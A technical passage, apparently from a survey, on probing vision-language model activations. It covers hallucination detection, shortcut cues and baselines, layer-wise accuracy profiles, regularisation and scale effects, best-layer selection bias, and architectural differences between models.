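At the last query token, seven of the eight models reach about 0.90 or more. For Gemma 3 12B, which hallucinated on about 11% of the questions, the threshold with the best balance of misses and false alarms caught 71% of the hallucinations, and 57% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that a system could refuse flagged questions or pass them to a stronger model before generating any text.

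The image-only columns show that some of this score can come from shortcuts. When the image comes first, neither of these vectors can reflect the question. An image alone cannot make an answer wrong, so an AUROC of 0.69 must come from the kind of image. The probe may have detected scenes that are hard to make out, or a style of picture typical of a difficult benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL, the probe reaches 0.79 from the image alone.

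Question type is another likely cue. Kogilathota and colleagues sorted the questions into eight domains, and the models' average hallucination rate ranged from 5.9% in the easiest domain to 46.9% for questions about time and video. A classifier that knew only the domain would have an AUROC of about 0.64, calculated from the published rates and the number of questions in each domain. The probes at the last query token do much better than that, but they did less well within each domain than on all questions together. Their average AUROC was 0.863 for recognising attributes, 0.694 for knowledge and identity, and 0.456 for time and video. This pattern would be expected if part of their overall score came from telling the domains apart. The time and video result is weak evidence and compatible with guessing, since there were only 170 such questions, about 34 of which would have been in the validation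 set.

The last column of the table, which covers the first layer probed, is harder to explain away. *HALP* labels this layer 1 in its methods section and layer 0 in its tables, so the vectors may come from before or after the first layer's computation. In LLaVA-NeXT and SmolVLM2 the AUROC is 0.50, as expected before the first layer if every prompt ends in the same token. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Phi-4 VL it is 0.86. If those vectors also come from before the first layer, the probe predicts errors from the identity of a single token. If they come from after it, the probe can use only what one round of attention collected from almost unprocessed words and image features. In either case, the model has had little chance to compare the question with the picture. Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC rises only from 0.86 to 0.92 by the final layer.

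A question-only baseline would settle much of this, but neither the paper nor its appendices report one. They also report no test on a benchmark that the probes were not trained on. Without the baseline, the rise from 0.69 at the image to 0.87 at the last query token could mean either that the probe detects the model's failure to match the question to the image, or that it has learned which questions these models tend to get wrong. Without the benchmark test, the 0.87 applies only to new questions from the same six sources, in roughly the same proportions. Kogilathota and colleagues acknowledge that relying on existing benchmarks may introduce dataset biases and limit generalisation.

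A probe that only recognises difficult questions could be enough for a system that refuses risky ones, as long as users ask the kinds of question the probe was trained on. But Kogilathota and colleagues also wanted to know whether a VLM encodes its own certainty or its propensity to hallucinate, and such a probe would not be evidence that it does.

### What the text alone can predict

Earlier results show that a question-only baseline can perform nearly as well as the probe. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, trained linear probes on the logits for the first token of a VLM's answer. These logits are a linear function of the normalised last-token vector, so the method is closely related to last-token probing. The probes had to recognise three kinds of prompt: questions the photograph could not answer, requests for harmful instructions, and questions with a false premise,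 such as asking what three cats are doing when the picture shows two.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text. LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP. The table gives the AUROC on each task.

| Input to the classifier | Unanswerable question | Harmful request | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image only | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
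| CLIP, text only | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CLIP, image and text | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-token logits | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The text alone gave an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting false-premise questions, even though the words "What are the three cats doing?" don't show whether the picture contains three cats. GPT-4 wrote both the false-premise and the normal questions, and it probably phrased them differently.

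The harmful requests show how hard such differences are to remove. Zhao and colleagues first took their harmless examples from other benchmarks, but this made the task much too easy. They then had GPT-4 write harmless questions in the format of the attacks and generated images to match. The text alone still reached 0.96. Checking the data by hand, they found that the attacks often contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace" and "discreetly", and that their images tended to be darker and gloomier.

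Zhao and colleagues concluded that most of the information in the logits came from CLIP and that the datasets might be badly biased. They called for data on which text alone or images alone would score close to chance, such as pairs of similar questions about one image, where the image can answer only one. They also suggested that LLaVA may outperform CLIP simply because it understands language better, in which case LLaVA without an image might also beat CLIP's text encoder. LLaVA's lead therefore does not prove that it compared image and text.

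Text-only baselines have since become more common, but they are often weak. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a non-linear probe on the correlations between a model's neurons to detect hallucinated answers in the MHaluBench benchmark. Its accuracy was 79% for InternVL3-1B and 91% for both Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. A linear probe on the averaged word vectors of the question and answer reached 65–66%, and one on text length reached 50–64%.

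The graph probe clearly uses more than length and vocabulary, but some of the gap of 13 to 26 percentage points could come from the text alone. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" have the same average, while the VLM's neurons respond to the full sentences. The text baselines were also linear, and the main probe was not.

Test questions whose wording points to the wrong label can help show whether a probe relies on wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used such questions on text-only language models, with probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests, each worded to disguise one attribute, probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted that attribute correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings. The probes evidently used information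 that these baselines missed, although a better text classifier might have found it too.

### Word position in captions

Some cues depend on neither the image nor the meaning of the text. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) had six VLMs describe 5,000 photographs and tested seven methods for detecting objects in the descriptions that were not in the photographs. It compared these methods with a detector that uses only the position of the object's first token in the description and rates later objects as more likely to be hallucinations.

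Position alone had an average AUROC of 0.797 across the six VLMs, compared with 0.813 for the best method, which adds up the attention from the object's word to the image. For both LLaVA-1.5 models, position divided by the length of the description beat all seven methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that VLMs tend to mention large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later.

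A detector could match this baseline without relying on position, so Chen and colleagues tested for that reliance by deleting every sentence before the one with the object and recalculating each detector's score. Deletion moves the object earlier, but it also removes the content of the deleted sentences. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with uninformative ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced," which removes the content but leaves the object's position almost unchanged. If deletion lowers a detector's score by 1 and replacement lowers it by 0.1, position accounts for about 90% of the drop.

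On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the drop for the detector that sums attention to the image, and 98% for one that sums attention to earlier words of the description. Attention weights sum to 1, so a growing description probably draws attention away from the image whatever the next word is. Position accounted for less of the drop for detectors that compare hidden states, about 20% for one that compares the object's word with the image patches and 67% for one that also compares it with the last token of the prompt.

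In one test, Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a plain grey image but kept the original description and labels. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two attention-based detectors lost little of their performance, so they had hardly been using the image. In another test, the prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first. Hallucinations then came earlier in the description, and the same two detectors fell to near chance. Position mattered less in the newer models in the study, such as Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 4.

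These detectors are fixed formulas for words the model has already written, and Chen and colleagues excluded methods that train a classifier, such as linear probes. A probe on the last token of the prompt cannot use a word's position in the description, because the description comes later. The result is still relevant to probes because it shows that a detector can take its input from deep inside a model and do little better than a cue that requires no access to the model. For a last-token probe, the nearest equivalent cue is prompt length, which can differ systematically between benchmarks. A researcher can adapt the intervention by adding neutral sentences before the question and checking whether the probe's predictions change.

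### Baselines and the cues they rule out

Five comparisons cover the cues described so far.

| Baseline | What the researcher does | Cue it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Trains the same kind of probe on prompts without their images | Wording, prompt length, and benchmarks with recognisable questions |
| Image only | Trains a probe on the vision encoder's output | Image style, and benchmarks with recognisable images |
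| Swapped image | Keeps the question and label, runs the model on a different image, and applies the original probe | The original probe's reliance on the text |
| Held-out dataset | Trains on all benchmarks but one and tests on the one left out | Features peculiar to the training benchmarks |
| Held-out question form | Trains on one phrasing and tests on others, including negations | The expected answer word and particular phrasings |

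The question-only baseline should process text as well as the probed model does. The most direct way to ensure this is to run the same VLM without an image and train the baseline on its last-token vectors. A word-count classifier also helps because it shows whether the cue is just the presence of a few words.

A probe that beats both the question-only and the image-only baseline may still only be adding two weak cues together. In Zhao and colleagues' data on unanswerable questions, CLIP's image features had an AUROC of 0.80 and its text features 0.72, but the two together had 0.86. A linear classifier trained on the concatenated image and text features is therefore a useful third baseline. It can add cues from both, but it cannot detect whether the question matches the image, for the same reason that no weighted sum could solve the earlier example with black and red backgrounds. A probe that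 clearly beats this baseline is more likely to reflect a comparison made by the model.

When a label depends on the image alone, such as whether it shows a dog, a high image-only score is expected, so researchers have to balance the suspected cue across the labels instead. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu et al., 2026) did this for image style in a benchmark for finding hallucinated words. Half of its 1,500 test questions are about AI-generated images, and 58.0% of the answers to these contain a hallucination, compared with 56.1% for the other half. A classifier that only recognised AI-generated images would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.51 for predicting which answers contain a hallucination. The benchmark also keeps all six models' answers to a question in the same part of the split. But its test questions come from the same five datasets as its training questions, so a probe could still benefit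 from other features of those datasets.

The swapped-image test measures how much a particular probe relies on the image, which the question-only baseline can't show because it only measures how well the text alone predicts the labels. In the invented dataset, the researcher could shuffle the photographs separately within the questions about people and the questions about giraffes, keeping the old labels. A probe that used only the question would still score 75%. A perfect probe would follow the new photographs and agree with the old labels only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Real photographs work better for this than a blank image, which is unlike anything the probe saw in training. Counterfactual images, which differ from the originals only in the concept, make the test stricter.

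A detector can score much lower on a dataset it wasn't trained on. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports results for DHCP, a trained detector that uses a VLM's attention patterns. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DHCP had an AUROC of 0.778 when trained on POPE and tested on the photo collection Pascal VOC, and 0.659 in the other direction. When DHCP was trained and tested on POPE with LLaVA-1.5, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.949 in *VIB-Probe*. The two papers may have used different settings, but that alone is unlikely to explain the larger gap of 0.29.

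A probe may also score lower on a new dataset because that dataset is harder. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a probe on hidden states averaged 0.939 on POPE but only 0.749 on AMBER. A probe trained on POPE that scored 0.75 on AMBER might therefore have lost nothing in the transfer. The fair comparison is with a probe trained on the new dataset.

A negated question can help show whether a probe detects the concept or the model's upcoming answer. Suppose a probe for dogs is trained with the prompt "Is there a dog in the image?" and classifies 90% of new photographs correctly. The researcher then applies the same probe with the prompt "Is the image free of dogs?" Its accuracy should stay near 90% if it detects dogs. If it detects an upcoming "yes" and the model answers both questions correctly, its accuracy should fall to about 10%, because every answer has switched. Accuracy near 50%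 would be inconclusive, since the new wording may have shifted all the vectors to one side of the probe's threshold. The AUROC is more informative in that case because it depends only on how the probe ranks the photographs.

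## Comparing probe accuracy across layers

A researcher who saves the last-token vector after every layer can train one probe per layer and plot accuracy against layer number. Some of these curves, called layer profiles, support the interpretation that the model works in stages, with information about the dog appearing in the vector first, then the decision, and then the wording. The shape of others depends partly on how the researcher fitted and tested the probes.

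### The usual profile

At the last token, accuracy usually starts low, climbs steeply over a few middle layers, and then levels off or dips towards the end.

Probe accuracy starts low because of the architecture. Before layer 1, the last token's vector is the same for every image, and attention may add little image information to it in the next few layers. If the label depends on both the image and the question, the model also has to compare the two before a linear probe can succeed.

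In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, each model's last-token accuracy climbed steeply several times, at about the same layers in all four document tasks. In Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the two main climbs were near layers 12 and 43 of 64. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that the model switches from one type of processing to another at these layers. But all four tasks asked for a yes/no judgement about an image in the same answer format, so the shared layers may be specific to that kind of judgement.

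How accuracy changes across layers also depends on the property being probed. When Theodoridis and colleagues probed for which of a truck's blinkers was on, chance-corrected accuracy at short distances rose from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. For counting pedestrians at 10 metres, Ovis2.5's accuracy rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to about 88% at layer 16. Accuracy for the presence of a nearby pedestrian did not rise in this way, because probes could already detect it almost perfectly in the vision encoder. However, the probed vectors included the mean of the image tokens. On the last token alone, even accuracy for presence would have to start at chance. For the direction in which a pedestrian was walking, accuracy stayed low throughout.

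Interventions support the idea that a VLM takes in the image mostly before and around the middle of the network. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, made the image tokens skip a range of layers and stopped the text from attending to them there. When they did this in the first six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, average performance on six benchmarks stayed above 90%, where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance without the image. When they did it in blocks of five layers, performance fell most around layer 8 and made no real difference near the end. The earliest layers may matter more than these results suggest, since Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' knockouts on the 13B model had their largest effect there.

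The dip in accuracy at late layers has several possible causes. Kawasaki and colleagues, whose best probe was often at an intermediate layer, suggest that later layers may prepare the next word instead of keeping the answer in linear form, or that further reasoning may dilute the answer. Palacios and colleagues observed a change that would fit the first explanation. They showed three VLMs photographs from ten classes and listed the classes as lettered options, changing the order between photographs. For each last-token vector, they measured the share of its 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this share peaked at 0.9 at layer 12 and later fell below 0.4, as the vectors regrouped by the letter of the correct option.

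However, regrouping need not lower a linear probe's accuracy. A linear probe can use a direction in which the vectors vary little, whereas nearest neighbours depend mostly on the directions in which they vary most. On other multiple-choice benchmarks, the accuracy of a linear probe for the correct answer levelled off around layer 14 of the same model, near the model's own accuracy. Applying the unembedding matrix to the hidden states gave good accuracy only in later layers. These layers apparently turned the already linearly decodable answer into the letter the model had to write.

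*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) examined the average of the image tokens and the average of the question tokens across the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. It divided the information about the answer into four parts: what only the image average provides, what only the question average provides, what both provide, and what only the two combined provide. The image-only part peaked early and then declined. By the last layer, the question-only part made up about 82%. That part can include visual information, because the question tokens had been attending to the image for 32 layers, so the result does not show that the words of the question alone determined the answer.

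### Yu and Lee's breed probes

Yu and Lee went further and used probes to divide LLaVA-1.5-7B into stages. They trained their 32 breed probes on a single anchor question, whether the image shows an animal. They then kept the probes fixed and changed the question in three ways:

- **Rewording.** The question means the same, and the answer is still "yes".
- **Negation.** The question names something that the photograph does not show, so the answer becomes "no".
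- **Format.** The question asks for 1 or 0 instead of "yes" or "no".

The photographs and their breeds stay the same, so any fall in accuracy must come from the question's effect on the last-token vector.

In the first few layers, rewording the question made little difference to probe accuracy. Accuracy then fell sharply, by about 40% at layer 13. In later layers, accuracy on reworded questions recovered to the level of the anchor question, but accuracy on negated questions stayed low. With the new answer format, accuracy peaked around layers 12 to 15 and then declined.

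Yu and Lee infer four stages. In visual grounding, the last token takes in image information regardless of how the question is worded. In lexical integration, the model combines the image with the question's specific words. In semantic reasoning, it forms an answer that does not yet depend on the format. In answer decoding, it turns that answer into a specific output token. They found the same order in two other VLMs, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, though Qwen2-VL alone divided its layers among the stages differently.

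The paper gives the boundaries inconsistently. Its conclusion assigns layers 1 to 4 to grounding and 5 to 13 to integration, but also says that layers 12 to 15 encode the decision, so layers 12 and 13 belong to both. Elsewhere it has accuracy under rewording declining across the first 11 layers, and places the peak under the new format at layers 10 to 15. The conclusion also speaks of three stages where the comparison between models lists four. Other measurements on LLaVA-1.5-7B don't settle on one boundary either:

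| Measurement | Layer |
|---|---|
| Skipping the image does most damage (Palacios and colleagues) | Around 8 |
| Nearest neighbours most often share a class (Palacios and colleagues) | 12 |
| Rewording lowers breed accuracy by about 40% (Yu and Lee) | 13 |
| Answer probe levels off (Palacios and colleagues) | Around 14 |
| Information shifts from image average to question average (Wu and colleagues) | 18–20 |

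These methods measure different things at different positions, so the spread is not a contradiction. It does make precise stage boundaries hard to defend.

### Lost or moved

A more basic problem is that a fixed probe can fail even if the vector holds as much information about the breed as before. The probe learned where activations for beagles and poodles lie under one question, and these positions may shift when the question changes.

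Suppose each vector has two numbers, and under the anchor question beagles are at (1, 0) and poodles at (−1, 0). The probe answers "beagle" when the first number is positive. The table shows four ways a new question could affect the vectors. "Centred" means the researcher first subtracts the average vector for the new question.

| Effect of the new question | Beagle | Poodle | Fixed probe | Fixed probe, centred | Refitted probe |
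|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shifts all vectors | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Turns the breed direction | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Removes the breed | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The drop Yu and Lee reported is compatible with any of the last three rows. Refitting a probe for each question, with the same photographs in the training and test sets, would distinguish the last row from the others.

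The late recovery is evidence against the breed information having been lost. If it had disappeared from the last token by layer 13, attention would have had to bring it in a second time. A simpler explanation is that the rewording displaced the vectors in the middle layers, and that they later returned to nearly the same place because both questions lead to "yes". For the negated question, the vectors have to end up where the model predicts "no". Yu and Lee trained the probe only on photographs that got a confident "yes", so its training data contained no such vectors.

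But the refitted probe might still do worse. When the question isn't about an animal, attention may carry less information about the dog into the last token, just as a question about a sofa can change how much the last token holds about the sofa's colour. We can only tell how much of the drop this explains by measuring the refitted probe's accuracy.

Other studies have found that fixed probes fail where refitted ones succeed. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred from one text model to a larger one did badly on datasets about programming code and human languages, but retraining them on the same features restored their accuracy. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a closer parallel to a changed question. Probes trained to predict question difficulty in one language did worse in another.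 They transferred best in relatively early layers, but were most accurate on the training language in deeper ones. A researcher who tested only transferred probes could have concluded that the deeper layers were losing the information, when they were representing it in a more language-specific way.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to predict how much a text model prefers one task to another. A probe for Qwen-3.5-122B's ordinary preferences had a correlation of 0.94 with them. After fine-tuning gave the model a sadistic character, the same probe's correlation with the new preferences was −0.10, while a new probe reached 0.71. This case is less clear than the dog-breed one because the preferences changed as well as the vectors, whereas the breeds stay the same.

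Two checks need no new training. The first is whether the fixed probe suddenly assigns most photographs to a few breeds. If it does, a common shift is likely, because adding the same vector to every photograph's activations raises some breeds' scores and lowers others'. The second is centring, which tests for the shift directly. Standardising with the new question's own means removes the shift and can therefore hide it, whereas using the anchor question's means keeps it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) stored each probe's means and standard deviations with the probe and reused them on new datasets.

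Even if refitted probes did equally well under every question, Yu and Lee's curves would still show at which layers the wording, the expected answer and the format displace the last-token vector most. That fits lexical integration, and late sensitivity to the expected answer fits answer decoding. The evidence for a reasoning stage is weaker. The model does not need the breed to answer whether the photograph shows an animal, and high breed accuracy under both formats shows only that the vectors are similar at those layers, not that the model has reached a decision.

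### Why accuracy can rise with depth

No layer can add to what the whole sequence holds about the image. Accuracy at the last token can still rise, for two reasons.

One reason probe accuracy can differ between layers is that attention brings in information from other positions. The last token's activation may contain no information about the sofa at layer 5 and receive its colour at layer 15, although the colour was at the image positions all along.

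The other is that computation can make existing information easier to read. In the earlier example of black and red backgrounds, suppose the vector has one number a for the colour in the image and another number b for the colour in the question, each +1 for black and −1 for red. No weighted sum of a and b can detect a match, so a linear probe gets 50%. If a feed-forward network adds a third number equal to a · b, which is +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, the probe gets 100%, even though a and b already determined the answer.

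Yilun Xu and colleagues made this precise in 2020 in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

H_V(y) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve without the vector h, and H_V(y | h) is the lowest it can achieve with h. The usable information is the difference between the two. If V contains every possible function, this difference is ordinary mutual information, and processing h cannot increase it. Processing can increase it when V contains only linear probes, as in the example, where the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. A layer profile roughly measures linearly usable information, so a rise is not paradoxical.

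Probing inside a layer can partly separate the two explanations. The researcher saves the last-token vector after attention adds its output, and again after the feed-forward network adds its own. Because the feed-forward network works on one position at a time, any rise in probe accuracy between these two points must come from information already in the vector. A rise at the attention step is harder to interpret, since attention may have brought in raw information or an answer the model had already worked out at another position.

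The blinker result probably involves both. In the vision encoder, probes on the average of all patches were near chance, but when Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right of the image separately, chance-corrected accuracy at 5 metres reached about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL. The encoder's output therefore contained the answer in the arrangement of the patches. The language model apparently had to gather this information and convert it to a form that no longer depended on the arrangement.

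### Differences in scale

Even if two layers hold equally usable information, probes on them can score differently because the vectors differ in size and spread.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream's vectors tend to get longer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that they grow fastest when the additions point partly in the same direction as the existing vector. For example, ten additions of length 1 give a vector of length 10 if they all point in the same direction, but about 3.2 if they are at right angles to one another.

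Differences in vector size between layers matter when the researcher uses the same L2 penalty λ for all of them. If a later layer's vectors are c times as large, the probe needs weights only 1/c as large to produce the same scores, so the penalty term λ · ‖W‖² falls by a factor of c². This is equivalent to fitting the original vectors with a penalty of λ/c². If the vectors are 20 times as large, the same λ is effectively 400 times weaker. Accuracy could therefore rise across layers only because the penalty was too strong for the early layers, or fall only because it was too weak for the late ones.

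A few coordinates can also be enormous. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) defines a massive activation as one that exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations appear in the early layers, stay roughly constant, and shrink near the end. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations were about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such spikes, one or two directions could account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. *Mind the Spike* (2026) notes that VLMs inherit these coordinates from their language models, and that the spikes usually occur at the first token or an early delimiter and sometimes at image tokens. A last-token probe may therefore avoid the largest spikes, while a probe on averaged image tokens may include them.

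The model can handle large values because each layer normalises its input first. The next layer's computation then depends much more on the vector's direction than on its length (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). An unscaled probe has no such normalisation, so differences in scale between coordinates can slow its training, a problem called poor conditioning. Suppose a least-squares probe is trained by gradient descent on two coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. If the step size lets the weight on the large coordinate reach its target in one step, the other weight closes only 0.01% of its gap per step. After 1,000 steps, 90% of that gap remains. The information is linearly decodable, but the probe needs more training steps to learn it.

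Theodoridis and colleagues' standardisation guards against this problem, and they also tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 at each layer. Kawasaki and colleagues used the last token's hidden state directly, with one initial learning rate of 0.001 and one pass through the data, which is only 391 steps for 100,000 examples in batches of 256. Their optimiser, Adam, helps by adapting the step size for each weight, but slow training could still explain some of the low accuracy in the early layers.

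The penalty still needs tuning after standardisation, because standardisation enlarges coordinates that barely vary, and a probe can then fit weak chance correlations in them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that linear regression without a penalty amplifies low-variance directions that correlate spuriously with the label, and that a penalty reduces their influence. The penalty can therefore change which directions a probe relies on as well as its accuracy. The researcher should use the validation images to choose λ separately for each layer.

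It also helps to check whether the profile keeps its shape under other penalties. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a check for probes on a model that makes predictions from tables. Average accuracy jumped by 0.29 to 0.32 between layers 8 and 9 at each of five penalty strengths, which covered a 10,000-fold range, so an unsuitable penalty is unlikely to explain the jump.

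The final normalisation needs separate treatment because it divides each vector by that vector's size. If dogs are at (3, 4) and cats at (6, 8), a linear probe can tell them apart. After normalisation, both are at about (0.85, 1.13), so no probe can separate them. Real classes rarely differ only in length, but a drop at the last entry of the Transformers list may come from this step rather than from layer 32. Plotting probe accuracy before and after normalisation as separate points distinguishes the two effects.

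Probe accuracy can plateau even if later layers don't use the probed information, because the residual connection carries it forward unless a later layer cancels or overwrites it. If layer 12 adds the breed to the vector, a probe may still find it at layer 30 even if no layer in between has used it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B changed the residual stream much less than the earlier ones, apart from the last few. High accuracy at layer 30 is therefore poor evidence that layer 30 processes the breed. To find out what a layer contributes, a researcher can probe the difference between its output and its input, though that difference may include a second copy of information already in the input.

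### The best of 64 layers

Papers often report the accuracy of the best layer, but the figure is too high if the researcher picked that layer by its test accuracy.

Suppose a model has 64 layers, none of which contains information about a binary label, and the 64 probes guess independently on 100 test images. Each probe's accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 64 accuracies is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, or about 62%. A given layer has only a 3% chance of reaching 60%, but the chance that at least one layer does is about 84%. With 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and the best layer would score about 51%.

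Kawasaki and colleagues took the maximum over layers and describe only training and test sets, so they may have chosen the best layer on the test set. But their test sets had between 6,111 and 10,000 examples, so the effect is small. Even if all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-VL 32B were equally good and independent, this selection would add only about 0.6 to 1.4 points to the best accuracies, which are between 70% and 93%.

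Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and their probes are tested on the same images, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This makes the bias from choosing the best layer on the test data smaller than it would be if the layers were independent. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best layers of each text model differed by less than 0.015 on the paper's correlation measure. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing the best of twelve layers on the test data gave accuracies only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than choosing it on other data.

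The difference can be much larger. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed models of electrical brain activity. Picking the layer by its test score raised the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also reversed the sign of the difference between the chosen layer and the output layer. Claims about a late dip depend on that difference. These figures overstate the bias because they include the effect of a poor choice on the validation data as well as luck on the test data.

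The remedy is to choose the layer on validation images, like any other setting. When there is too little data for a separate validation set, researchers can use cross-validation. *Character Information in Language Models* split its data into three parts and, for each part, used the layer that did best on the other two. Layers can also tie for the best score. In *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), layers 16 and 19 both scored 0.372 on validation data, compared with 0.333 for the input to the first layer. The researchers chose layer 16, which was in the middle of a broad plateau in the scores.

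The layer where accuracy peaks is harder to establish than the peak accuracy itself. A confidence interval at each layer shows how much of the curve could be noise. Theodoridis and colleagues redrew all their charts using the lower bound of the Wilson interval and found the main patterns largely unchanged. To test the location of a peak, a researcher can resample the test images with replacement and find the best layer again. If the peak falls anywhere between layers 14 and 25 across 1,000 resamples, the data do not support a claim that it is at layer 18. Each resample should use the same images for all layers, so that differences in accuracy between layers don't come from differences in the images.

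### Applying one layer's probe to another

Two layers can have equal accuracy and represent the property in different directions. To find out, the researcher applies each layer's probe, unchanged, to the vectors of every other layer. Here is an invented result for the dog probe:

| Probe trained on | Tested on layer 8 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 88% | 61% | 53% | 50% |
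| Layer 14 | 60% | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| Layer 20 | 54% | 88% | 92% | 90% |
| Layer 28 | 51% | 84% | 90% | 91% |

When each probe is tested on the layer it was trained on (the diagonal), accuracy is nearly flat across layers, at 88%, 91%, 92% and 91%. The off-diagonal cells, where probes are tested on other layers, show a change between layers 8 and 14. From layer 14 on, the probes are almost interchangeable, as they would be if the residual stream carried the same direction forward from layer to layer.

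*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found a similar pattern in Gemma-3-27B with text inputs. Probes at layer 2 already predicted the model's preferences with a correlation of about 0.6, and the correlation peaked at about 0.83 on a plateau from layer 26 to layer 35. Probes from layer 26 onward worked well on one another's layers, but probes transferred poorly between early and late layers. The correlation rose smoothly across layers, so it did not show where the probe direction changed.

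Comparing the probes' weights is a less reliable substitute. The same paper warns that two probes can have nearly perpendicular weights and still make similar predictions, because many sets of weights give almost the same scores on vectors that vary in only some directions.

When a probe trained at layer 14 fails at layer 28, the cause is ambiguous, as it is when a probe fails to transfer between questions. If the vectors at layer 28 are larger or have a different mean, the layer 14 probe's threshold may assign every photograph to the same class. Centring each layer's vectors and reporting AUROC removes most of this problem. If the transferred probe's AUROC is also low but a probe trained at layer 28 does well, the property is still linearly decodable at layer 28, in a direction that the layer 14 probe does not pick up.

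## Comparing probe accuracy across models

Suppose a researcher trains a dog probe on the last token after layer 16 of two models and gets 92% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 88% for Qwen3.5-2B. These accuracies come from quite different measurements, even though both are labeled "last token, layer 16". Layer 16 is halfway through LLaVA-1.5 and two thirds of the way through Qwen3.5-2B. The last token is a colon in LLaVA-1.5 and a line break in Qwen3.5-2B, and its vector has 4,096 numbers in LLaVA-1.5 and 2,048 in Qwen3.5-2B. By layer 16, LLaVA-1.5 has run full attention over the prompt 16 times and Qwen3.5-2B only four times, because most of Qwen3.5-2B's layers use another mechanism.

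### How the image enters the language model

In LLaVA, the projector's outputs occupy positions in the sequence, and all image information in the last token's activations comes from those positions through attention. Other designs differ in where the image features enter the model or which positions can use them.

Llama 3.2 Vision doesn't include image patches in the token sequence. The prompt contains only a marker where the image belongs, and cross-attention at certain layers gives the text positions access to the vision encoder's features. A last-token probe still works, but before the first cross-attention layer it can't beat chance on a label that depends only on the image. If the earliest layer in the *HALP* study comes before that point, the probe reached its AUROC of 0.86 for this model without any information from the image.

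"Last image token" is hard to define in this design. A researcher could probe either the image marker, a text position that can gather information from the whole picture, or the encoder's last vector, which never passes through the language model's layers. Neither corresponds to the last of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, so a table that puts both designs in one "last image token" column mixes different quantities.

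Qwen3-VL puts image tokens in the sequence and then adds more image features further up. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, passes each set through its own projector, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. At the image positions, the update becomes

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)) + v(l+1)

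where v holds the extra features and is zero after layer 3. The last token receives nothing directly, but attention can bring it the new features from the next layer on. This breaks the rule that no layer can add to what the whole sequence holds about the image, since v comes from outside the sequence. It also affects extraction. A hook on one of these layers may capture the image positions before the addition, and the check that subtracts one hidden state from the next will fail there unless it includes v.

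In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested what such extra features do. They recoloured objects in 64 photographs from red to blue and fed the recoloured version to either the main input alone or the later inputs alone. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring at the main input changed 65–74% of the answers about the object's colour, while recolouring at the later inputs changed none. In DeepStack, the earlier model that Qwen3-VL took the idea from, the figures were 5% for the main input and 63% for the later ones.

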